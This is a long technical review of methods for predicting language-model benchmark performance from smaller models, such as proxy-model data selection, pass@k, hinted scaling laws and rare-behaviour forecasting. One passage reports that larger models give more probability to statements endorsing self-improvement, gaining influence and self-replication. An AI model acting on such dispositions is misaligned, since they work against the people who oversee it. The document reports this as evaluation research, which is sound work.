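C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. When α is 2, a model scores 88% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 12% if it is one unit below.

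A computer program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. The paper's version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. This matters over long periods, because old models score near zero on new benchmarks and new models score near 100% on old ones. Simply averaging each model's scores would penalize models that took harder tests.

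The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get an overall number. A highly specialized model may get a low number even if it excels in its field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for areas such as mathematics on the same scale, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall has a small mathematical peak.

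*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares this composite with single benchmarks as predictors of the time horizons measured by METR, an evaluation group. A model's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long those tasks take people. The composite explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. GPQA Diamond alone came fairly close to the composite, at 75%. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, explained 97%, but with data from only about ten models. The tests were again fixed, and the scores and time horizons came from the same models.

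### Where the common factor comes from

Scores could be correlated even if models had no general ability. One reason is that the samples mix old models with new ones. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of the same generation, but developers improve both from one generation to the next. If the variance between generations is twice the variance within them, the correlation across all models is about 0.67. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, but warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

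Size has a similar effect, which is why *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* objects that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for size. Training methods and data also improve over time, so adjusting for size alone can't settle the matter.

Selective reporting is another possible cause, because developers may leave out tests on which their model did badly, which would make its abilities look more even than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated their analysis on two independent collections of scores, HELM and Every Eval Ever, and got median errors of 2.9 points on both. On HELM, however, guessing each benchmark's median gave an error of only 4.1 points. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and publishes the results whatever they are, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

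Developers also train for many of the same tests, and some prepare their models more than others. To even out preparation, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it. In a post about the work, Zhang (2026) reports that across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the benchmarks agreed only modestly without this step, with two benchmarks putting about 76% of pairs of models in the same order on average. The rankings became more alike after the extra training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for two mathematics benchmarks, using a method that needs no training examples.

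Equalizing preparation made the benchmarks agree more. They should have agreed less if unequal preparation had produced the common factor, so it seems to hide some of what models have in common. The result also counts against peaks as predictors. A model that ranks about the same on every test has few peaks relative to its peers, so some of the peaks in ordinary scores probably came from familiarity with the test.

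But equal preparation at the end can't undo the training that came before it. Burnham describes two possible explanations for the common factor. A single ability may govern performance on many tasks, so that improving it improves them all, or the abilities may be separate and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, though Burnham took the Claude component as slight evidence for separate abilities. A better test would be to check whether scores still follow the general factor on an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. Such a benchmark is hard to identify because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

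## Choosing training data with small models

Developers often choose the data for a large model by training a small one on each candidate dataset. These small models differ only in their data, whereas most of the comparisons so far mixed models that differed in size, age and design. If researchers also train a larger model on every dataset, they can count how often the dataset that gave the best small model also gave the best larger one.

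In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 datasets. Some were well-known collections of web text, and others were mixtures of these, versions without code or Reddit posts, or versions filtered for quality in different ways. For each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. The resulting 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The researchers wanted to predict the billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

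### Counting the pairs

Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that small-model and large-model scores rank in the same order. With n datasets there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so four datasets give six pairs and 25 give 300. The scores in this example are invented.

| Dataset | Small model's average | Small model's science score | Large model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 53 |
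| C | 37 | 38 | 47 |
| D | 35 | 28 | 44 |

The small models' averages and science scores each rank five of the six pairs correctly (83%). The averages wrongly put A ahead of B, and the science scores wrongly put C ahead of A. A developer who relies on the averages will choose A and end up with a large model 3 points worse than the best available, while one who relies on the science scores will choose B, the best option. Decision accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although only a mistake about the best option leaves the developer with a worse large model.

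In the real data, the average scores of models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of the 300 pairs in the right order. In the ten-test model from the first section, a predictor would need a correlation of about 0.81 with the outcome to do as well. Training a 150-million-parameter model takes about 2% of the compute needed for a billion-parameter one. Among the small models, larger ones did better, and decision accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. No method could be expected to get every pair right, because the outcome is noisy. For some datasets, the scores from repeated billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tasks.

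*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) audits these results to see how large the mistakes could be. It finds that decision accuracy never guarantees a choice within one point of the best dataset, but in practice the model sizes that ordered more pairs correctly also tended to lead to smaller mistakes.

### One size or a fitted curve

Ranking datasets at a single size ignores how fast each one improves. A developer could instead train several sizes on each dataset, fit a scaling law, and choose the dataset with the highest predicted score at full size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this. Their standard version first predicts the loss L on a task from the training compute C, and then the accuracy from the loss:

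L = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a/(1 + e^−k(L − L₀)) + b

The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each dataset and task. This version's predictions for the billion-parameter models were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, and the best version's by 2.6. None of the eight versions was better for choosing between datasets than a single-size ranking that used the same amount of compute. An error of 3 points can easily reverse the order of two datasets with similar scores, and a fitted curve needs an accurate slope as well as an accurate height.

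Ranking datasets at a single model size can't show whether one will overtake another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the high accuracy of such rankings that this is relatively rare, but they also saw the datasets' curves cross often and couldn't easily tell real crossings from noise. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gives a clearer example of a reversal. Developers can repeat a small dataset many times during training. With a dataset derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24 at 35 million parameters, but a higher loss at 80 million.

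Some reversals come from how developers run the small experiments. They often train every small model with the same settings, although the best settings depend on the dataset and developers would tune them for the large run. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) recommends training the small models with an unusually low learning rate, so each training step changes the parameters only slightly. The small models' rankings of datasets then correlated with the large models' rankings at above 0.92 for all three model designs tested.

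### Tests that pick winners

The benchmarks differed greatly in how much compute they needed to be useful. ARC Easy, a set of simple school science questions, ranked the datasets consistently well with about 100,000 times less compute than the target models used. HellaSwag, SocialIQA (questions about social situations) and Winogrande gave almost no information until the small models passed some threshold, after which their rankings improved steadily. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, ranked the datasets better than chance only with partly trained copies of the billion-parameter target models.

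Some of these differences came from the scoring. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the average probability they gave to the right answer, decision accuracy on two coding benchmarks rose from a nearly useless level to about 80%, with the large models still scored in the ordinary way. Small models that can't write a working program still differ in how much probability they assign to one. At small sizes, scores that ignored the wrong options did at least as well as scores that penalised them, which fits the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that probabilities on wrong options are hard to predict. Close to the target size, plain accuracy tended to do better. Two mathematics benchmarks stayed near chance however the small models were scored, unless the researchers also scored the large models by probability.

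Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheap way to tell in advance which benchmarks would be useful. Signal is how far apart a benchmark places different models:

signal = (highest score − lowest score)/mean score

Noise is how much one model's score wobbles near the end of training. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and the score can change noticeably from one to the next even when the model is hardly improving:

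noise = standard deviation over the last few checkpoints/mean score

Suppose 25 small models score between 30% and 42% on a benchmark, with a mean of 36%, and a typical model's last five checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The signal is 12/36, or 0.33, and the noise is 0.6/36, or 0.017, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. If the standard deviation were 3 points instead, the ratio would be 4, and many of the apparent differences between datasets would be due to when training happened to stop.

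Across benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, while neither signal nor noise alone correlated with it much. The 0.79 is probably a little high, because the researchers tried more than 20 measures of signal and kept the one that worked best, though several others did nearly as well. They also trained 20 models of a billion parameters each, with different seeds or data orders, and found that benchmarks with noisier scores across checkpoints also varied more between runs. Measuring checkpoint noise is therefore a reasonable substitute for training the same model many times, which few developers can afford.

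Using more questions helped less than expected. A sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions had higher decision accuracy than all of MMLU, which has more than ten times as many questions. AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions that the researchers generated with a language model, was the largest benchmark, and its scores varied the most between checkpoints.

### Does a chosen subset beat the full average?

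Leaving out the parts of a benchmark that are mostly noise might improve it. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the best. Decision accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher with the best 16 subjects than with the full benchmark, or about 8 of the 300 pairs. For AutoBencher, it was 5 points higher with six topics than with the full set.

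The chosen subset did better, but by a small margin, and Heineman and colleagues describe no second group of datasets on which they checked the chosen subjects. This makes the test circular only to a limited degree, because they ranked subjects by signal and noise, not by whether each subject's scores pointed to the right datasets. But the subset sizes, 16 and 6, come from curves that already showed the results. The researchers also suspected that subjects with a low signal-to-noise ratio contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions have errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance would put about seven there, so the evidence is weak.

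The results for whole benchmarks show larger differences. These figures are for 150-million-parameter models predicting billion-parameter ones. Bits per byte measures how low a probability a model assigns to the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy with ordinary scores | With bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
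| ARC-C (harder school science) | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| BoolQ | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

ARC Easy beats the 30-benchmark average by 16 points. With ordinary scores, only six of the 30 benchmarks beat the average, so one picked at random would usually have done worse than the average. With bits per byte, 15 benchmarks beat the average.

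The average includes tests on which small models score at the floor, and these add noise but no information, as described in the first section. Small models can hardly do the mathematics benchmarks, and with ordinary scores most of these ranked datasets about as well as a coin toss. Noise between checkpoints also makes the average less reliable. With models of 60 million parameters, the 30-benchmark average had a decision accuracy of 62%, which rose to 77% when the researchers averaged the last five checkpoints of both the small and the large models. ARC Easy's decision accuracy was 94% with or without this averaging.

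The table shows how well small models' scores on each benchmark predict the ranking of datasets on that same benchmark at larger scale. For example, ARC Easy scores at 150 million parameters are very good at predicting which datasets will do well on ARC Easy at a billion. This doesn't show that one narrow test predicts broad capability better than an average does. Testing that would require using small models' ARC Easy scores to predict large models' average over many benchmarks, and neither *DataDecide* nor *Signal and Noise* reports that comparison. The same problem affects the MMLU subset, which may have become easier to predict partly because the researchers changed what they were predicting.

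*FLUX* (2026) provides scores for a very small comparison of whether a small model's average score or its highest score better predicts broad ability after scaling. The paper introduces a dataset, also called FLUX, and compares it with two others, DCLM and FineWeb. The researchers trained models with 530 million and 1 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on nine benchmarks. The smaller models' average scores ranked FLUX first (48.2%), DCLM second (47.1%) and FineWeb third (44.1%), and the larger models' averages gave the same order. All three smaller models scored highest on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Ranking the datasets by the smaller models' PIQA scores puts FineWeb ahead of DCLM, which gets one of the three pairs wrong.

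Taken one at a time, the nine benchmarks correctly predicted the order of the larger models' averages in 25 of 27 comparisons. In both misses, a dataset with a lower average had an early lead on one test. FineWeb led DCLM by 0.8 points on PIQA, and DCLM led FLUX by 1.5 points on ARC-C. Both leads had disappeared by a billion parameters. The average did best and most single tests did nearly as well, as the ten-test model would predict. However, three datasets are too few to be conclusive, and gaps this small could be luck.

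The most useful test also changes with scale, so a forecaster can't assume that the best test at one model size will still be the best several sizes up. Among models of about 1.5 billion parameters, Heineman and colleagues found a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.7 for SocialIQA and only 0.9 for a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. At 7 billion parameters, the ratio for the mathematics set was 4.5. At 32 billion, the ratio for SocialIQA was down to 2.0 because all the models had similar scores.

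### Following an expert's solution

Small models' scores on hard reasoning tests are worse than uninformative in some cases. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, followed a billion-parameter model through training and found that its accuracy on competition mathematics tended to fall, while models 13 and 32 times larger steadily improved on the same data. Their alternative, rBridge, doesn't ask the small model to solve anything. A much stronger model writes out a solution, and the small model reads it one token at a time. At each step the researchers record the probability p that the small model gave to the next token, and calculate

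token score = −log(p) × w

The weight w is the stronger model's confidence in the token, rescaled from 0 to 1. It is meant to give less importance to tokens that reflect style or layout. If the small model gives a token a probability of 0.05, −log(p) is 3.0, so the token adds 3.0 to the total when w is 1 and 0.6 when w is 0.2. A lower total is better.

On the *DataDecide* models, rBridge reached 80.8% decision accuracy using those with fewer than 100 million parameters, and matched the other measures with 100 to 733 times less compute. But the outcome was the average of only two benchmarks, ARC-C and CommonsenseQA (everyday common sense), so this is not a forecast of broad capability.

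Koh and colleagues also used one-billion-parameter models to predict how a 13-billion-parameter model would improve as it trained on more text. Across six reasoning benchmarks, the typical error was 1.4 points, compared with 3.7 using the small models' ordinary scores. Most of the improvement came from using written-out solutions, since the error was only 1.5 points without the weights.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, combining ten ways of scoring each token with eight ways of weighting it to get 80 measures. The best one for choosing data was the share of the expert's tokens that were among the small model's five most likely guesses, with common tokens counting more. On the 25 datasets, it exceeded 85% decision accuracy with models of about 4 million parameters, using roughly a hundred-thousandth of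 the target model's compute. They estimate that matching this with ordinary benchmark scores would take about 10,000 times as much compute. This time the outcome was the average over all ten benchmarks, so the measure did forecast breadth, at least within multiple-choice tests.

Patel and colleagues say that they selected among the 80 measures after seeing the results, which makes the best one look better than it is. In another experiment, they ranked 18 models from different families on six hard reasoning benchmarks. The best single measure had an average rank correlation with the models' real scores of 0.62 when they chose it using all the results, and 0.54 when they chose it on four benchmarks and checked it on the other two, which gives some idea of the size of the effect. A weighted combination of all 80 measures, checked in the same way, reached 0.81. rBridge had a correlation of only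 0.33, slightly less than the 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text, so a measure that ranks datasets well may be poor at comparing finished models.

These methods get a lot of information from very weak models, but none of it comes from peak abilities. The score averages the small model's performance over every token in a solution, which may contain hundreds. A model that predicted one step very well and the rest badly would get a poor score. The experiments support looking for finer measurements when small models score near the minimum, and they suggest that averaging over thousands of token predictions can work when averaging over a few right-or-wrong tests doesn't.

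### Predicting the score itself

Sometimes the developer has already chosen the data and wants to know how good the large model will be. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text per size. Training all 16 took about 1% of the compute used for the two models whose scores they wanted to predict, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. As in *DataDecide*, they predicted the loss on each task first and then the accuracy, but they let model size and amount of text affect the loss separately.

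On four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the predictions were within about 2 points. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. The four successes are encouraging because Lourie and colleagues found that task scores often don't follow simple curves.

Forecast accuracy on a benchmark did not always match how well the benchmark ranked datasets. The ladder predicted that the 13-billion-parameter model would score 77.2% on ARC Easy, but it scored 87.2%. Yet ARC Easy was the best of the 30 benchmarks at ranking datasets. On SocialIQA the same forecast was off by only 1.7 points, but with ordinary scores the benchmark ranked only 55% of dataset pairs correctly. The two studies used different target sizes, so the comparison is loose. One likely reason is that the datasets' scores are far apart on ARC Easy, so an error that affects them all equally doesn't change their order, while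 on SocialIQA they are so close that a small error reverses it.

### Which early leads last

A small model may be better at science than at law because its training data contained more science, because science questions are easier to learn from, or because law requires a bigger model. Each explanation implies a different change in the gap as models scale. Held, Hall and colleagues measured how such gaps change in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025). They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. At each budget, they tried different combinations of model size and amount of text, then used the best one.

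They assume that the error E in a domain falls with compute F as a power law:

E = αF^−β

A larger β means faster improvement. Dividing one domain's error by that of a baseline domain gives the relative error G:

G = γF^Δβ

γ is the ratio of the two α's, and Δβ is the baseline's β minus the other domain's. As compute increases, the gap narrows if Δβ is negative, stays the same if it is zero, and widens if it is positive. Suppose the baseline's β is 0.05 and the other domain's is 0.07, so Δβ is −0.02. If the other domain starts with 20% more error than the baseline, a hundredfold increase in compute will reduce the excess to about 9%.

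On MMLU, Held and colleagues compared the humanities, the social sciences and a miscellaneous group with science and mathematics, where the small models were strongest, and found that the gaps narrowed.

| Training data | Humanities: gap at 10^18 | Gap at 10^20 | Social sciences: gap at 10^18 | Gap at 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | 29% | under 5% | 16% | under 5% |
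| DCLM (filtered web pages) | 21% | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages and rewritten text) | 21% | 4% | 9% | none |

The smallest models did better in science than in other subjects, but the larger ones did not become science specialists with any of the three datasets, though those trained on DCLM still had a sizeable gap in the humanities. The small models' strength in science also wouldn't have helped anyone choose between the datasets, since all three produced it.

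As compute grew, the gap between models' performance on American English and Canadian English narrowed, while the gap stayed roughly constant for Singaporean English and widened for Sri Lankan and Nigerian English. These gaps changed by less than 1% for each tenfold increase in compute, but that was enough to change how the varieties ranked. Models trained on CommonPile were at first worse at Singaporean than at Nigerian English, but were better at Singaporean by about 6 × 10^19 operations. Across ten varieties, models improved faster on those that had more English speakers online at the time linguists collected the test material (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84). This suggests that the amount of relevant text affects how quickly a skill improves, and that a small model's current score may not indicate that rate.

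In a third comparison, Held and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to answers endorsing risky behaviours. Answers in favour of self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more probable with scale, while those in favour of scheming or resisting correction mostly stayed flat or became less probable, so the gap between the two groups widened. The models only assigned probabilities to written statements, so this doesn't show how they would act.

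A small model's lead in a skill is better evidence about that skill in a larger model if the lead grows across several small sizes than if it is bigger but shrinking. Held and colleagues also found that increasing model size changed relative performance on the English varieties, while training a model of fixed size on more text improved performance on all of them about equally and left their ranking unchanged. A developer who wants to know whether a lead will last therefore needs to train small models of several sizes, because a lead that persists when one model is trained for longer could still disappear in a larger model.

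## Rare and assisted successes in models that score near zero

A model that scores zero on a benchmark may never solve the problems, or may solve them too rarely for an ordinary test to detect. Forecasters want to tell these cases apart because scaling may turn a success rate of one in a thousand into one in ten. In this section, "peak" means a model's best attempt at a task rather than its best subject.

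### One success in a hundred attempts

If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The 63% chance given earlier, for a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, is 1 − 0.99^100.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
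| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Pass@k can separate models that have the same single-attempt score. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on a benchmark per attempt, while another always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. Both score 1% on single attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, the first reaches about 63% and the second stays at 1%.

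The measure is useful only if someone can check the answers and guessing rarely works. On four-option questions, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that average scores are poorly suited to early warning, which requires knowing the most an AI agent can do with enough resources to get around incidental failures. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. By that measure, GPT-5 solved 46% of FrontierMath's 290 problems with 32 attempts at each, compared with 29% with one attempt. Each doubling of the attempts added less than the one before. Epoch AI pooled all its runs of every model and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It expected later models to solve those problems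 reliably, and guessed that even endless repetition with the same models would level off below 70%.

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026. Later models therefore solved most of the problems that no model had solved in 2025, so the absence of a success was a poor reason to consider a problem out of reach. This score doesn't show whether the rare successes were informative, because by then models were solving nearly all the problems, with or without an earlier success.

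### Sampling until something works

With a fixed number of attempts, a tester wastes effort on easy problems and may still see no success on hard ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let the number vary. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it has succeeded r times, and then estimates its success rate as

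r/K

where K is the number of attempts it took. They set r to 1 or 2 and usually gave up after 100,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues had made progress visible by changing the scoring rule, but PassUntil keeps the original rule and simply measures smaller success rates.

To extrapolate those rates, Hu and colleagues reasoned from the loss. The probability of writing a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the loss on each token falls as a power of model size N. If all the tokens improve at the same speed, then

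success rate = e^(−c/N^α)

where c and α are constants fitted to the smaller models. For instance, α might be such that each doubling in size cuts the exponent by 30%. A success rate of 0.01% would then rise to 0.16% with the first doubling, followed by 1.1%, 4.2% and 11%. A test with one attempt at each of 100 questions would probably show nothing at the first two sizes.

The team trained two series of models on different data. They used the models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the performance of one with 2.4 billion, fitting either one curve per test or one curve per question. For questions that the small models almost never solved, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

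| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve per test | Forecast from one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs), first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (naming films), second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The best of these forecasts missed the true value by 0.05%, and the worst of the question-by-question forecasts missed by 19%. Both errors are small for success rates this low, but the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used in the fit.

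PassUntil also overstates low success rates when r is this small. If the true rate is 1% and sampling stops at the first success, the estimate averages about 4.7%, because a success on the first attempt counts as a rate of 100%. Stopping at the second success lowers the average to about 1.9%. The forecasts can still agree with the outcomes if both contain the same kind of error, but the percentages are not exact.

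The formula failed on eight tasks that required models to pick up odd patterns from examples. On five, performance improved faster and faster with scale, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no successes even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step in a chain of reasoning followed the formula, improvement would slow down, because the hardest step would eventually limit the whole chain. They suggested instead that a model may contain several ways of solving a task, and that a fast-improving one takes over as the model grows. Curves based on this idea fitted the data better, but the researchers had no direct evidence that this happens inside the models.

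### Giving a small model part of the answer

Measuring a success rate of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 attempts for each success observed, so it may take less compute to make the problems easier. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models varying amounts of help and used the results to forecast how larger models would do without help.

The researchers tried three kinds of hint. Truncation gives the model the beginning of a worked solution, and the hint level H is the fraction shown. Masking gives it the whole solution with random words blanked out, and H is the fraction left visible. For both of these, the researchers removed the final answer so that the model couldn't just copy it.

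The third kind, logit mixing, has the model write its answer jointly with a stronger model, the teacher. Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a raw score, or logit. The method adds the two models' logits:

combined logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit

At H = 0 the model works alone, and at very high H the teacher in effect writes the answer.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even in models that scored near zero without hints. More help also had much the same effect as more scale. van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fitted one formula to both:

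accuracy = the larger of F and B + (A − B)/(1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the training compute, or of the number of parameters. F is the minimum accuracy, and A and B are the upper and lower ends of the S-shaped curve. The β's determine how much scale and help matter. To forecast a larger model's score on the original benchmark, the researchers put in its size and set H to zero.

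An invented example shows where the information comes from. Here β₁ is 2, β₂ is 8, and the curve runs from 0 to 100%.

| Training compute | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 operations | 0.03% | 2% | 12% |
| 10^20 operations | 0.2% | 12% | 50% |
| 10^23 operations | 50% | 98% | over 99% |

Without hints, both small models score near zero, too close to distinguish with a few hundred questions. With H at 0.75, they score 12% and 50%, which shows the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, while comparing the columns shows the effect of a hint. In this example, raising H by 0.25 has the same effect as ten times more compute, so the small models' hinted scores determine the large model's unhinted score. The forecast depends on this equivalence holding well beyond the sizes tested.

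### The Delphi forecast

In the most detailed test, van Adrichem and colleagues used Delphi, an open family of models trained for studying scaling. The models covered twelve compute budgets, from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations, and the largest had 25 billion parameters. The team trained some of the models themselves so that every budget below the top one had three models with different random seeds.

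Delphi's loss is easy to forecast. According to *About Delphi*, a description by the hosting company FriendliAI, a forecast from smaller models came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss, using 300 times less compute. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, is much harder to forecast because every model below 10^22 operations scored between 0.5% and 2%. When van Adrichem and colleagues first predicted the loss on written solutions and then used it to predict accuracy, their forecast was nearly flat and was off by 16 to 24 points. The models available for the second step all had near-zero accuracy, so their results couldn't show at what loss accuracy would start to rise.

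Hints worked much better. The team provided them through logit mixing, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and the worked solution in the teacher's prompt. Using models trained with at most 10^20 operations, they forecast the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 10^23 operations to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores was off by 13 points, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

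The researchers also tested four families of post-trained models, three from Alibaba's Qwen series and one, Gemma-3, from Google, on competition mathematics (AIME) and part of Humanity's Last Exam. Here they averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. Across these families and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for forecasts from ordinary curves.

The 21 points arise partly because an ordinary curve predicts badly when it has almost nothing to fit. From the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted nearly 100% accuracy for the largest, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast missed by 3.0 points. Guessing zero would have missed by 12, so hints still helped, but by less than the comparison with the ordinary curve suggests. An error of 4.3 points is also large when the true score is 12%.

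### What the hints require

Every kind of hint in the study used worked solutions. GSM8K comes with them, but for the other two benchmarks the researchers had leading models write solutions, kept those with the right final answer, and had a model remove that answer. Developers can still use such hints to compare cheap training recipes on problems that stronger models can already solve, but the need for worked solutions is a serious obstacle to predicting when models will first solve a problem that nobody has solved.

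Small models must also be able to use the help. Delphi models below 10^22 operations scored at most 12% under truncation, even when they saw the entire solution up to the final answer. In forecasts across more than a tenfold increase in compute, masking alone predicted scores that were much too low, and truncation alone predicted scores that were much too high. The average of the two predictions did well because the errors partly cancelled, which may not happen with other models.

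Logit mixing can help very weak models, but it needs a good teacher model that uses the same tokenizer. In the Qwen2.5 family, smaller models sometimes outperformed larger ones at the same hint level. Their logits favored particular tokens less strongly, so the teacher's logits more often determined the outcome. Rescaling the teacher's logits mostly fixed this and cut the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points. The researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem, and they don't present it as an established part of the method.

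Random differences between training runs also affect forecast accuracy. Across nine forecasts of the largest Delphi model, the average error was 3.3 points when the team averaged over all available seeds and 10.2 points when it used only one seed per budget.

To show that not every kind of help is informative, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a hint that simply supplies the correct answer with probability H. A model with an unhinted accuracy of a then scores

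H + (1 − H)a

At H = 0.5, every model that scores zero without a hint scores 50% with one, whether it is close to solving the problems or nowhere near. The scores are higher but add no information beyond a. A useful hint has to leave some of the work to the model, so that better models benefit more from it.

Pass@k is also a kind of help, since it gives the model more tries. When the researchers used it in place of written hints, it generally gave better forecasts than ordinary curves but worse than the average of masking and truncation.

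### Starting near the end of a task

A hint can also be work that another model has already done. In coding tasks with many steps, a base model usually fails because it can't operate the tools, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could write the needed code. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) replayed successful runs by stronger models and reran each task's tests after every code change to find the first one that made the tests pass. They then gave base models everything before that change and let them attempt it themselves.

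Ten base models made 16 attempts at each task, using replayed successful runs from one coding benchmark. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their post-trained versions' scores on another, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems. For ordinary HumanEval scores, the correlation was −0.39. More attempts didn't always strengthen the correlation. When the replayed runs came from SWE-bench Verified itself, it fell from 0.99 with 16 attempts to 0.91 with 32, because the strongest models solved most of the tasks and their scores bunched together.

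Yu and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigns to the stronger model's decisive change, which doesn't require the base model to succeed at all. This measure's correlation was 0.96, which is effectively the same as 0.95 with only ten models. Much of the information therefore seems to come from testing the model on the right step, whether or not it ever gets that step right.

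The forecasts compare a model before and after further training, so they don't show what a larger successor would do. Different companies also post-trained the models differently. When Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical further training, their order stayed the same, though with only three models this could happen by chance.

### Extremes in small and large samples

Extreme results are sometimes used to predict other extremes. A model may give a certain kind of output so rarely that a test with 1,000 queries never shows it, although it would appear among millions of queries from the public. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of such an output for each query in a small sample, then used the highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger sample.

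They first convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high values of ψ, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ often falls linearly as ψ rises. The team fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. Along that line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the top query by the same factor.

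If the top query has a probability of one in a million in a sample of 100, and one in 10,000 in a sample of 1,000, then −log p falls by a factor of 1.5, from 13.8 to 9.2. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 6.1 for a sample of 10,000, or a probability of about 0.2%. For a sample of 100,000, the forecast is about 1.7%.

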